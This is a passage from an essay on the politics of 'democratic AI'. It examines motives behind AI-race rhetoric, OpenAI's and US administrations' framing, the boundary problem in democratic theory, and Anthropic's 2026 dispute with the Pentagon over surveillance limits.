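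A self-deceived executive believes the claim, but mainly because it's convenient. The best evidence would be a double standard. He might accept weakly supported reports that China is ahead, demand proof of any report that it's behind, and treat criticism as bad faith. Careless people also reason unevenly, so a critic would have to show that the errors consistently favour the executive's interests.

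A third possibility is a sincere belief that happens to serve an interest. Someone who feared dictatorship long before joining an AI company, and who would keep saying so even if it cost the company money, isn't deceiving anyone. It's easy to show that such a belief is convenient, but that alone is a weak charge against the person who holds it. The convenience can still matter for an organisation as a whole, because companies and ministries may prefer to promote people whose convictions suit the organisation. A whole industry could then share a convenient belief even though each person holds it honestly. Evidence for this would come from patterns of hiring, promotion and resignation.

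Finally, other people can exploit a speaker's language. A writer may propose a coalition of democracies with strict conditions, and a lobbyist may then repeat the proposal without them. Securitizing language is especially easy to exploit, since anyone who wants exceptional measures can cite a threat to survival. A critic would have to trace who borrowed the words, what they asked for and which qualifications they left out. The original writer may be blameless or careless, but becomes more responsible if they notice the misuse and say nothing.

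### A convenient claim can still be true

Even if a critic proved that an AI company makes more money whenever Washington is afraid of China, that wouldn't show that Washington has nothing to fear. Concluding that a claim is false because of people's reasons for making it commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether it's true.

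Morgenthau thought it was "both futile and deceptive" to explain foreign policy only by the motives of statesmen, because people barely know their own motives and good motives often produce bad policies. Neville Chamberlain wanted peace and, as far as Morgenthau could judge, cared less about personal power than many other prime ministers, yet his appeasement of Hitler helped make the Second World War inevitable. Winston Churchill's motives were narrower and more concerned with personal and national power, but his policies were morally and politically better.

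Carl Schmitt's Nazism is a good reason to read him with suspicion, but it doesn't show that governments never misuse the word "humanity". Critics who quote him on that basis should likewise accept that reasons to distrust AI executives don't show that the executives' claims are false.

A speaker's motive affects how much to take on trust. Anyone can examine the argument that export controls would slow China down, and its merits don't depend on who makes it. But when a company reports how quickly its own unpublished research is accelerating, outsiders must rely partly on the company's honesty and care. If the company also benefits from the answer, they have a good reason to want independent measurements.

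A government's promise to use superintelligence for everyone's benefit is even harder to check, because there is nothing to verify until the government has superintelligence, and by then nobody may be able to hold it to its word. Even if its current officials are sincere, their successors may not be.

The charge that these appeals are cover can therefore justify distrust and demanding constraints, even if every premise of the argument for a democratic lead is true. The constraints should work whether or not the people in charge have good intentions. Niebuhr quotes the Puritan minister John Cotton, who advised giving mortal men "no greater power than they are content they shall use". This advice applies to anyone who might control superintelligence, including the Chinese government, so it isn't a reason to prefer a Chinese lead to an American one.

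### Tests that outsiders can apply

Conduct is easier to observe than motives, so one useful test is whether a policy would change if its stated aim were national power instead of democracy. A government might plan to build data centres, restrict chip exports and speed up research for the sake of democracy. If a plan for national power would contain all the same items, the commitment to democracy probably wasn't shaping the original plan. A real commitment should make some difference, such as a ban on domestic mass surveillance or a say for partner countries in how the coalition uses its AI.

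This test can mislead when two reasons support the same policy. Morgenthau discusses Britain's decision to go to war in August 1914, after Germany violated Belgium's neutrality. Britain was a guarantor of that neutrality, but it had also tried for centuries to keep hostile powers out of the Low Countries. Either reason could justify the decision, so we can't tell from the decision alone which one mattered.

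A more informative test is whether speakers apply the value to their allies and to their own state. In 1908 a senior British official, Hardinge, told the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, that if France violated Belgian neutrality in a war against Germany, Britain would probably not "move a finger". Grey replied that this was to the point. In 1915 Theodore Roosevelt wrote to Grey that he would have opposed England or France if either had treated Belgium as Germany had. Grey's 1908 reply suggests that neutrality mattered to him mainly when Germany was the violator. Roosevelt passes the test, but the only evidence is his own statement about a hypothetical case.

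Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, ran a similar test on Google's Gemini chatbot. In January 2025, Gemini listed human rights abuses by China's leader, Xi Jinping, but refused to answer similar questions about the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. By the time she published her article, it wouldn't answer questions about any political figure. One person's questions to one chatbot prove very little about Google, but the test would be easy to repeat with many more leaders and systems.

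Another test is whether speakers accept the limits that the value implies. Democracy implies at least that people in power answer to courts and voters, so a government or company that appeals to it should accept oversight it can't end. Povolny notes that people who prefer AI development in the West often cite the legal remedies democracies offer. She thinks this argument is weaker if a president ignores federal courts, as she says President Trump was threatening to do. For international order, Carr suggested asking whether those who profit most from it concede enough to make it tolerable to those who profit least.

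Who gains is the easiest thing to find out, but on its own it shows the least. Vaccine makers profit from vaccination, but that doesn't make vaccination a bad policy. Knowing who gains mainly helps decide where to apply the other tests more strictly, especially when the people who gain also supply most of the evidence and would suffer little of the harm if they were wrong.

### The dispute over Biden's slogan

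When President Joe Biden described the United States as fighting a global battle for democracy against autocracy, his critics raised many of the objections that critics of "democratic AI" raise now. Chivvis (2021), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, revived Niebuhr's critique and warned that the US foreign-policy elite's habits of primacy and exceptionalism would probably serve the country badly in a more competitive world.

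Common Dreams' *Biden Embraces Autocracies and Deteriorating Democracies to Challenge China* (2023) focuses on the leaders Biden worked with. His second Summit for Democracy, in March 2023, opened with a panel that included the prime ministers of Israel and India, Benjamin Netanyahu and Narendra Modi. The article accuses both of trying to sideline democratic opposition at home.

The administration had already given a partial answer in its 2022 National Security Strategy. It said the main danger came from powers that "layer authoritarian governance with a revisionist foreign policy", for example by waging wars of aggression, undermining other countries' democratic processes or exporting repression. It added that many non-democracies renounce this behaviour, while Russia and China do not. This is a coherent reason to work with a friendly autocracy. The Western Allies fought alongside Stalin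 against Hitler, and that alliance is not good evidence that they didn't care about democracy.

But making this reply means giving up the slogan, because it distinguishes countries by how they treat other countries rather than by their form of government. Critics can then ask whether Washington applies the new standard evenly. Common Dreams asks which side Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are on if they wage wars of aggression and use technology for repression, and which side the United States is on when it disables the system for settling world trade disputes.

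Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state, gave another reason for concentrating on China, which he said was the only country with both the intent to reshape the international order and, increasingly, the power to do it. That explains the policy better than the slogan does, but it's largely an argument about power, and it would be about as strong if China were a democracy that wanted a different order.

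Biden also argued that democracy would lose its appeal if authoritarian China prospered while American democracy stagnated. Common Dreams replies that this has rarely happened, and cites a 2022 survey of African leaders, who preferred China to the United States as a partner on infrastructure by 46% to 9%, but preferred the United States on governance and the rule of law by 32% to 1%. This supports the critics' claim that a country can work with China without losing faith in democracy. It also slightly supports the administration's case, because it suggests that American political institutions have an appeal apart from American money and military power.

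The critics have a better case on human rights at the United Nations. China wants collective rights, such as a right to economic development, to have the same status as individual rights. Members of the Biden administration argued that this would dilute individual rights and let autocrats speak in their people's name. According to Common Dreams, the overwhelming majority of democratic developing countries disagree with Washington about this. That makes it hard for the administration to present its position as the democratic side of the dispute, though the position could still be right.

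Common Dreams argues that American leaders have come to identify democracy with their own country's power and alliances, which it attributes to insecurity after two decades of setbacks. Morgenthau and Niebuhr described a similar tendency. Common Dreams does not accuse the administration of simply lying, but it warns that dividing the world into blocs may strengthen militarism and nationalism in every country, including the democracies. In that case, the policy could damage democracy even if all its supporters are sincere.

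## From "democratic AI" to AI that favours one nation

"Democratic AI" can mean three different things. It can mean that the people affected by an AI have helped decide its rules. It can mean that the AI respects liberal rights, such as free expression and freedom from arbitrary surveillance. Or it can just mean that the AI belongs to a state with elections, or to a company based in one.

An AI system can be democratic in one of these ways without the others. An elected government might own a system that spies on its critics. A company that answers to no electorate might build a chatbot that protects everyone's privacy. Voters worldwide might approve rules that silence a religious minority.

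Arguments for democratic AI usually start from the claim that people should have a say over technology that will shape their lives, or that nobody should have to live in an AI police state. They usually conclude that the United States or a group of democracies must lead. That conclusion is about who owns the AI, so it follows only if an American-owned AI would give people a say and protect their rights. Concluding that the AI should favour Americans requires a further premise about whom it ought to serve.

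### How OpenAI's use of the phrase changed

OpenAI uses the phrase "democratic AI" often enough that the shift towards favouring one nation is easy to follow. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) describes how the leading AI companies first promised progress for all of humanity, then over about two years began to talk about a contest between nations. Werner's main example is Sam Altman's Washington Post article of July 2024, in which "we" refers to both Altman and the United States, making it hard to notice that the interests of a company and a country might differ. Werner agrees that AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage, but thinks this way of talking makes conflict with China more likely.

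In May 2025 OpenAI used all three meanings of "democratic AI" when it announced OpenAI for Countries, its programme to help other countries build data centres. It defined the term mostly by rights. On participation, it said it was excited to work on "future directions for global democratic input", but gave no method or date. It was much more specific about ownership. OpenAI wanted ten projects in the first phase, all coordinated with the US government, and partner countries would invest in Stargate, its American data-centre venture. It called a close partnership with the US government the best way to advance democratic AI, but didn't explain why.

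OpenAI also promised each country a customised ChatGPT that would be "of, by, and for the needs of each particular country". This adapts Abraham Lincoln's phrase but replaces "the people" with a country's needs. In practice, a country's government decides what those needs are, which matters a great deal if the government is unelected.

Ten days later, in a note on security, OpenAI restated its mission of benefiting all of humanity and listed three principles for pursuing it abroad: keeping its lead in technology, building a coalition that promotes "U.S.-built democratic AI", and keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. Two of the three are about staying ahead, and none gives people in other countries a say. By June 2025, "democratic AI" was almost a synonym for American AI. In a paper that month, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "in advancing democratic AI, America is competing"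 with China's autocratic version.

In its July 2026 principles for national security work, OpenAI argued for a premise missing from its earlier documents, that democratic governments need access to powerful AI to govern it and defend themselves. It said that if authoritarian states have powerful AI and the United States and its allies don't, the balance of power could shift against human rights. OpenAI also admitted that giving powerful AI to any government risks concentrating power. It refused to support mass domestic surveillance, decisions to use force without appropriate human judgment, or attempts to evade legal oversight. The next month, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) announced an initiative to help oversight bodies understand how governments use AI. OpenAI has therefore kept the rights-based meaning of "democratic AI" and made it more detailed.

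But OpenAI's ban on surveillance covers only a government's own population and other people within its jurisdiction. If an American agency used OpenAI's models to monitor millions of people in Brazil, the ban wouldn't apply, although OpenAI separately rules out gross violations of human rights. Governments have long treated foreign intelligence differently from domestic policing, so this limit is conventional. Still, it reduces a right that everyone is meant to have to a protection against one's own government.

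### Three mandates for a superintelligence

Suppose an American company builds a superintelligence under an elected government, and its engineers have to write down whom it serves. They could choose among these mandates:

- **Serve all people.** Give everyone's interests equal weight, wherever they live.
- **Serve the coalition.** Give equal weight to everyone in the member democracies, and help outsiders only when this costs members nothing.
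- **Serve the United States.** Give equal weight to all Americans, and help foreigners only when this costs Americans nothing.

The three mandates often lead to the same action. If the system discovers a cheap way to prevent malaria that anyone can copy, all three allow it to publish the discovery. They lead to different actions when there isn't enough of something for everyone.

Imagine a new infection and a medicine that always prevents death from it. Factories can make 30 million courses in the first year. Without treatment, one in ten high-risk patients dies, and one in a thousand low-risk patients. The United States has 2 million high-risk patients and 28 million low-risk ones. The rest of the coalition has 8 million high-risk and 28 million low-risk patients, and there are another 20 million high-risk patients elsewhere. A system that follows each mandate literally would distribute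 the medicine like this:

| Mandate | Courses for the United States | Courses for other coalition members | Courses for everyone else | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve all people | 2 million | 8 million | 20 million | 3,000,000 |
| Serve the coalition | 12 million | 18 million | 0 | 1,020,000 |
| Serve the United States | 30 million | 0 | 0 | 228,000 |

Serving the United States instead of all people saves 28,000 more Americans, but 2.8 million more people die in other countries. The numbers are invented, and the gap is deliberately large. A real American government would have selfish reasons to send some medicine abroad, since infections cross borders and angry allies can retaliate. Those reasons would weaken if the United States had a decisive strategic advantage.

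In this example, the effect of a national preference also depends on its strength. A system that counted one American life as equal to 50 foreign lives would still send 20 million courses outside the coalition, because treating a high-risk patient prevents 100 times as many deaths as treating a low-risk one. The preference would have to exceed 100 to 1 before a low-risk American came ahead of a high-risk foreigner. A milder preference would matter only when the benefits of treating two patients were closer. For example, if there were just 20 million courses, a lottery among high-risk patients would reach about 1.3 million of the 2 million Americans in that group, whereas even a slight preference for Americans would reach all of them.

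The mandates would also lead to different results in a trade dispute. Say the United States and Japan disagree about a steel tariff, the most likely compromise would ruin steelmakers in Vietnam, and Vietnam is outside the coalition. A system that serves the United States would look for the best deal Americans could get Japan to accept. One that serves the coalition would treat American and Japanese workers alike but ignore Vietnamese workers, and one that serves everyone would consider workers in all three countries. Japan therefore has good reason to ask whether it is joining a coalition that will share control or helping the United States to dominate.

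Each of these systems could be democratic in its ownership, and each could respect its users' privacy and free speech. Of the three meanings of "democratic", only participation would much influence the choice of mandate, since the 20 million high-risk patients outside the coalition would be very unlikely to vote to go untreated.

### From democracy to dominance in Washington

American officials have said much more about why the country should lead in AI than about whom a superintelligence should serve, and their stated purpose for leading has changed. President Biden spoke of a struggle between democracy and autocracy, whereas the first line of Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan refers to "global dominance". In September 2026, Trump justified keeping the lead by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", which treats winning as an end in itself. An elected government could use the win to serve everyone,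 but Trump's remark doesn't commit it to doing so.

Other American politicians have been more explicit about nationality. According to Transformer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Taken literally, that rules out Britain, Japan and every other democracy along with China. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) quotes the former senator Kyrsten Sinema, who warned that China would program AI with Chinese values and concluded that American values should be "the values of the world" and that "we control this global AI agenda".

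If democracy had been shaping American policy, the policy should have changed when the administration stopped emphasising democracy, and some of it did. Biden restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and his administration published an AI Bill of Rights. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. His Action Plan calls for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws, building infrastructure faster and buying more AI for the government, especially the Defense Department. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". He argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to make its own chips.

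The change in chip policy probably had little to do with democracy, though. Both administrations wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, but they disagreed about how. Transformer traces Biden's restrictions partly to the belief that AGI might arrive soon and give its first holder an irreversible advantage. Several of Trump's officials doubt that AGI is close, and if they are right, there is less reason to withhold chips.

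The better evidence that democratic values made a difference is in civil liberties and safety, where Biden's administration at least wrote down principles. Drexel, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute who supports competing with China, thinks such documents are often for show, and that most of Washington assumes American values will spread by themselves if American technology wins. His counterexample is the internet. American engineers designed it to resist central control, but China turned its part of the network into a tool for censorship and surveillance, with help from American companies. This is a good reason to doubt that American ownership is enough to make AI democratic in any other sense. Drexel wants a presidential council or congressional commission to work out what democratic AI should do for people, which suggests that the government doesn't yet know.

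### Democratic AI for states without free elections

The first partner in OpenAI for Countries was the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of Gulf monarchies. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the programme as "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships". OpenAI and partners including the Emirati company G42 and the chipmaker Nvidia planned a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi, and expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. The UAE would also invest in Stargate's sites in the United States, on top of an earlier commitment of $1.4 trillion to the American economy. OpenAI said the earlier commitment would help America "maintain its technological leadership". The UAE would be the first country to make ChatGPT available nationwide.

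Sherwood News objected to the talk of democratic foundations because the UAE and Saudi Arabia are monarchies with a history of human rights violations. It also saw a problem with the US government in effect approving another country's "sovereign" AI project. If democracy means that the people affected decide, the second objection applies to any partner country, including a democratic one.

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) asks thousands of country experts to rate specific features of political systems, such as media censorship, and combines the ratings into indices. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord et al., 2026) uses V-Dem's data to sort countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies, which hold no multiparty elections for the executive. For 2025, it classes the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar as closed autocracies, along with China.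 On V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, the UAE and Qatar are in the second-lowest tenth of countries, and China and Saudi Arabia are in the lowest.

V-Dem now classes the United States as an electoral democracy, no longer a liberal one, for the first time in over 50 years. Its liberal democracy score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, which puts it 51st of 179 countries. The fall was about three times larger than any other country's that year, and came mainly from weaker limits on the president, weaker rule of law and less freedom of expression.

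These figures are uncertain. V-Dem's range for the American score runs from 0.51 to 0.62, and its measures of election quality still rest on the 2024 vote. Nord and colleagues mark the United States as a country that might still belong in the liberal category. Their report also includes a commentary by four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, who call the boundaries between categories arbitrary and some of the report's conclusions overstated. But the same four don't dispute the American decline, which they describe as the big story of the year.

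OpenAI can reply that its definition of democratic AI described the product, not the customer, so a monarchy can buy democratic AI just as it can buy an uncensored newspaper. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) lists OpenAI's rules for every partner country. OpenAI won't let anyone use its models for persecution or mass surveillance, and if local law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. For someone in Abu Dhabi, a chatbot that discloses censorship is clearly better than one that doesn't. The programme also includes Estonia, which V-Dem ranks fifth in the world for liberal democracy and where OpenAI is testing a localised ChatGPT for students.

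The evidence is mixed on whether a plan for national power would look any different from what OpenAI has done. Such a plan wouldn't need the rule about admitting to censorship, which counts in OpenAI's favour. But it would very plausibly start with the UAE, which has money to invest in American data centres, while a plan to spread democracy almost certainly wouldn't. OpenAI also applies its values unevenly. It treats China's form of government as a reason for alarm but works with the UAE, which V-Dem puts in the same category.

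OpenAI has since moved some way towards accepting limits. In its July 2026 principles, it conceded that some important American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". It said strategic alignment should not decide such cases by itself, and that it would also consider human rights, the strength of the law and whether anyone could meaningfully oversee the use. This is a sensible standard, but OpenAI published it more than a year after the Emirati deal and wrote it for national security and law enforcement, not for data centres. It also relies on courts, lawmakers and auditors for most of the oversight, and these are the institutions a closed autocracy is least likely to leave independent.

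### Four defences of these policies

A common defence of selling to autocracies is that they would otherwise buy from China. Drexel says that China's low prices give it an edge in building AI infrastructure in the Global South, and that cheap Chinese models are spreading, but he gives no figures. Even if he is right, price matters less in the Gulf because the UAE, as Fortune (2025) remarked, has plenty of money. Sacks also used similar reasoning to argue for selling American chips to China itself, so it doesn't give a reason why supplying one autocracy helps democracy and supplying another endangers it. The defence is a reasonable argument for keeping American companies in the market, but that aim is commercial and strategic rather than democratic.

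In defence, Chris Lehane of OpenAI argues that a company has to be present in a country to influence it. He told Axios (*OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*, 2025) that there was a window to get much of the world building on democratic AI before it had to choose between democratic and autocratic AI. His colleague Jason Kwon told a forum in Malaysia that "infrastructure is destiny", and that the programme would help countries determine their own future.

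OpenAI's presence in the UAE could well help, because a company with Emirati customers can refuse requests or withdraw its models. But the UAE gains influence too, because it hosts an expensive data centre and helps pay for others in the United States. The history of the internet in China is also discouraging, if Drexel is right that American companies there strengthened the state's control. The best evidence for Lehane's view would be a case in which OpenAI turned down something a partner government wanted and the government gave way. Until there is one, I would call this defence plausible but untested.

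There is much better evidence that a flawed democracy can still correct itself. Nord and colleagues report that countries have reversed roughly 70% of episodes of democratic decline in the current wave, often around the end of the first electoral cycle. American elections had held up through 2025, and the United States still scores far above China on democracy despite its decline. Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional debate, also says the country still has free and fair elections, but warns that legislation in Congress and a Supreme Court case could soon weaken them. The 70% figure comes from a world without superintelligence, so it would be a poor guide if a president could use AI to avoid the correction, which is the danger Amodei describes. A correction at home also might not change how the government treats people abroad.

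The last defence is that governments may properly put their own citizens first. Nearly everyone accepts some version of this. It is a moral claim, so V-Dem scores can't settle it, but the medicine example suggests how far it extends. Treating a high-risk American before an equally sick foreigner is ordinary partiality, but treating 28 million low-risk Americans while 2.8 million people die abroad goes beyond that, and "citizens first" could describe either. Trump can use this defence consistently, since he has said openly that he wants America to win. OpenAI would find it harder to use, because it wrote in July 2026 that its duty is "to all of humanity" and that its interests are broader than any one government's.

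## How the interests of non-citizens drop out of the argument

A government can neglect foreigners without any official disliking them or deciding that they matter less. An American politician who ignores a problem in Ohio may lose votes there, but ignoring a problem in Kenya loses votes only if some Americans care about Kenya. A superintelligence that does what the American government wants will give Kenyans' interests about as much weight as the government does.

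Non-citizens have some influence over an elected government. Some voters have relatives abroad or think it wrong to hurt people anywhere. Foreign governments bargain for their own citizens, and treaties and courts protect some of their rights. But voters can lose interest, governments can leave treaties, and bargaining would achieve little against a country with a decisive strategic advantage.

An argument for a democratic lead in AI can start from everyone's interests but end up considering only those of Americans. Aschenbrenner and Amodei want to spare all of humanity from permanent dictatorship, but their remedy puts in charge governments that answer only to their own voters. Kenyans are among the people the plan is meant to save, but they have no say in how the AI treats them. Amodei's entente would offer Kenya a share of the benefits if it joined, but a share of the benefits wouldn't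 give Kenyans a say in what the AI does.

### Who "the people" are

Democracy means rule by the people, but that doesn't settle who counts as the people. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. A vote can't solve it, because someone would first have to decide who may vote. Most countries inherited their answer from wars, treaties and former rulers. This is usually tolerable, because most of what a parliament decides mainly affects people inside the country.

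One popular answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives because they are otherwise likely to be subject to forces they can hardly control.

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that the principle reaches much further than most of its supporters had thought, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. Suppose Americans vote on whether to share a superintelligence's medical discoveries with Africa. Africans gain if the vote is yes, but if it is no, someone could say that nothing has changed for them, so they never had a claim to vote. The voters' decision would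 then determine who had a right to take part in making it. Goodin concluded that the principle must include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, and since almost anything could be on the agenda, nearly everyone in the world would get a vote on nearly everything.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then can't draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. For example, it would give a herder in Mongolia a vote on a library in Ohio. Ben Saunders objects on different grounds in *Defining the demos*, where he argues that democracy is about people acting together, not about everyone who has an interest at stake. He would let a group govern itself as long as it respects limits on what it may do to outsiders, much as individuals may run their own lives if they don't injure others.

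Superintelligence weakens both objections. A system with a decisive strategic advantage could change the herder's life, so giving her a say no longer seems absurd. Saunders's approach would protect her only if something could stop American voters, or the officials they elect, from harming outsiders.

The United States has about 4% of the world's people, and not all of them can vote. A superintelligence controlled by its elected government could be democratic for Americans. Everyone else would be in a position more like that of people in India under the British Empire in the 1930s, who had no vote for the Parliament in London, though nearly every adult in Britain did.

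Defenders of a democratic lead can fairly reply that nobody knows how to hold a worldwide election about AI, that many people couldn't vote freely in one, and that the Chinese government doesn't answer to voters at all. For Americans, the difference between the American and Chinese governments is enormous. But a Kenyan has no vote in either country, so she needs to know what each government would do to outsiders and what would stop it. America's free press and independent courts may help her somewhat, because Americans who learn about abuses abroad can object to them.

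### A policy that helps citizens and costs everyone else

Suppose a superintelligence could carry out a policy that gives each of 340 million Americans 10 units of welfare and lowers the welfare of each of the other 7.9 billion people by 1 unit. The population figures are roughly accurate, but the welfare figures are invented. Americans gain 3.4 billion units and everyone else loses 7.9 billion, so if everyone counts equally, the policy does 4.5 billion units more harm than good.

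Let *w* be the weight given to a foreigner's interests when a citizen's count as 1. The policy passes if 3.4 − 7.9*w* is greater than zero, so *w* must be less than about 0.43.

| Weight of a foreigner | Weighted total, in billions of units | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.5 | Reject |
| 0.5 | −0.55 | Reject |
| 0.43 | about 0 | Break even |
| 0.25 | +1.4 | Accept |
| 0 | +3.4 | Accept |

The policy can pass even if nobody thinks foreigners should count for so little. Say voters would give a foreigner a weight of 0.6. Officials know that foreigners' welfare decides few elections, so they convey only 60% of this concern to the engineers. The system then uses a weight of 0.36 and accepts the policy, which it would have rejected at 0.6.

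Because the rest of the world has so many more people than the United States, the weight given to foreigners' interests greatly affects how much harm the system would accept. At equal weights, it would accept a policy only if each American gained more than 23 units for every unit each foreigner lost. At a weight of 0.1, a little over 2.3 units would be enough. At 0.01, it would accept a policy under which each foreigner loses four units for every unit each American gains.

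The result of a vote would also depend on who takes part. If only Americans vote, and they vote for their own interests, the policy passes unanimously. If everyone has an equal vote, 96% vote against it. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* describes another option, in which people have influence in proportion to their stakes, and finds it the better fit if democracy is a way of aggregating interests. Each American has ten times as much at stake as each foreigner, so Americans would have about 30% of the influence and would still lose.

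Equal votes wouldn't always give the best result, though. If the policy gave each American 30 units instead of 10, it would do more good than harm, but 96% of the world would still have reason to vote against it. So giving everyone a vote is different from giving everyone's interests equal weight. An American superintelligence could weigh everyone's interests equally without giving foreigners a vote. That would be much better for foreigners than having their interests ignored, but they would still depend on whoever set the weights.

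### The people of autocracies

China's 1.4 billion people are among the 7.9 billion outsiders in this example. They are also the people on whose behalf Americans most often argue against autocracy. Speaking for them can be proper, because people who live under censorship can't easily speak for themselves, and ignoring the detention of Uyghurs would not show them more respect.

But censorship also makes it hard for them to contradict outsiders who claim to know what they want. A woman in Xinjiang might want the Communist Party gone and still not want the United States to have military superiority over her country, since she could be among the first people hurt in a war. The argument for a democratic lead gives great weight to her interest in being free of her own government, but much less to her interest in how the American government would treat her afterwards.

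Defenders could answer that the first interest is far larger. That is very likely true for someone in a detention camp, but it's less clear for most of the population. Asking advocates what losses to Americans they would accept for her sake is one way to find out whether they count her interests or merely cite them. An AI that helped her only when doing so also weakened Beijing would treat her freedom as a means to American security.

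### What duties to compatriots allow

Cosmopolitans hold that a person's nationality doesn't affect how much their interests matter, so on their view *w* should be 1. The philosopher Peter Singer argued for something close to this in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He held that anyone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes, and he saw no reason why it should matter whether the child is nearby or thousands of miles away.

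The political theorists David Miller and Yael Tamir defend special duties to compatriots. In *On Nationality* (1995), Miller argues that nations are ethical communities whose members owe one another more than they owe outsiders. He also thinks shared nationality creates the trust a welfare state needs. In *Liberal Nationalism* (1993), Tamir argues that liberals already rely on such ties, because they take for granted that a state redistributes wealth among its own members and that most people become citizens by birth. If Miller and Tamir are right, a government may spend more on its own citizens than Singer would allow.

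Neither Miller nor Tamir lets a government do whatever it likes to everyone else. Miller accepts that people everywhere have basic rights that other nations must respect, and Tamir wants each nation to recognise that others have the same claims as its own. Their arguments support building a hospital at home before building one abroad, but not taking a hospital away from foreigners. The imaginary policy above takes something from 7.9 billion people, so a duty to compatriots can't justify it just because *w* is below 0.43. A single weight for foreigners is too crude here because it treats taking a unit from someone as equal to not giving them one. Miller and Tamir's arguments are stronger for the medicine example in the previous section, which was a case of not giving.

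Goodin had made a related point in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988). A government may conscript its own citizens but not foreigners, and it may harm its own citizens by damming a river as long as the river doesn't flow into another country. So special duties to fellow citizens don't simply make foreigners count for less. Goodin thought these duties were a division of labour, in which each state looks after its own people because this is an effective way to carry out duties that everyone owes to everyone, much as a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor.

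This justification is weaker when people have no effective protector. If the United States had a decisive strategic advantage, the Kenyan government couldn't protect Kenyans from it. Goodin's reasoning then suggests that America's duties to Kenyans would grow with its power, and that "citizens first" would be hardest to defend in the situation the race is supposed to bring about.

Some AI policies are hard to classify as either harming people or failing to help them. Building superintelligence hastily seems closer to harm, because it exposes everyone to the risk of an accident and most of them never agreed to it. Defenders may say that an American superintelligence that favored Americans would still leave foreigners better off than if China built one first. This could be true, and if no third option exists, it is a good reason to prefer the American system. But it doesn't justify the bias,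 because the United States could win the race and then treat foreigners fairly. The same argument could also be used to excuse almost any treatment that was slightly better than what China would do.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed publicly about limits on military AI. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since November 2024. According to a federal court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (N.D. Cal. 2026), the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to all except mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

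On 24 February Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the company three days to drop these exceptions. Amodei publicly refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never applied to an American company.

Descriptions of Anthropic's limit on surveillance differ slightly. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) ruled out "mass domestic surveillance" but supported "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions". Anthropic's legal complaint, quoted by Wittes (2026) in *The Situation*, refers to "surveillance of Americans en masse". Parloff (2026), who covered the case for the legal publication Lawfare, described the limit as applying to the US population.

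The descriptions differ slightly in whom they cover. "Domestic" seems to include a Mexican living in Texas but not an American living in Paris, while "Americans" suggests the reverse. None of the descriptions covers a Mexican in Mexico. The limit therefore left out nearly all of the 96% of humanity who live outside the United States, with Americans abroad a possible exception.

American law also treats Americans and foreigners very differently. Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, explains that the Constitution protects domestic communications, whereas a statute known as Section 702 and Executive Order 12333 let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. Wittes adds that Section 702 surveillance, though vast in scale, is aimed at individual targets, so it isn't technically mass surveillance. He also warns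 that "mass surveillance" has no settled meaning in American law, and that Anthropic's limit was too vague even as it applied to Americans.

Amodei had a good reason for wanting stricter limits on surveillance than the law requires. The American government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. That reasoning applies at least as well to foreigners, whom American law protects less. Yet Anthropic asked for stricter limits only for Americans and accepted whatever surveillance of foreigners the law allowed.

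Irion thinks this should unsettle the rest of the world. In *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?*, the campaign group Privacy International objects that AI companies with customers everywhere treat non-American users as "acceptable collateral". It quotes the UN human rights chief as saying that international human rights law does not permit indiscriminate mass surveillance, even for national security. A commenter on the forum post *Why is Anthropic is okay with being used for disinformation?* argues that a company that wants the arrival of superintelligence to go well for the world shouldn't privilege its home country.

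Defenders reply that spying at home is more dangerous than spying abroad. A government can arrest its own critics, and if it watches opposition parties and journalists, it can undermine the elections that are supposed to restrain it. IHRB's *Anthropic's line in the sand*, a commentary from a human rights institute, praises Anthropic for recognising that AI could easily become a tool of repression. These are good reasons to put domestic surveillance first. But a government can also bomb people abroad or pass their names to a friendly dictator, and those people can't vote it out. So the reply supports a stricter rule at home, but it doesn't show that foreigners need no protection.

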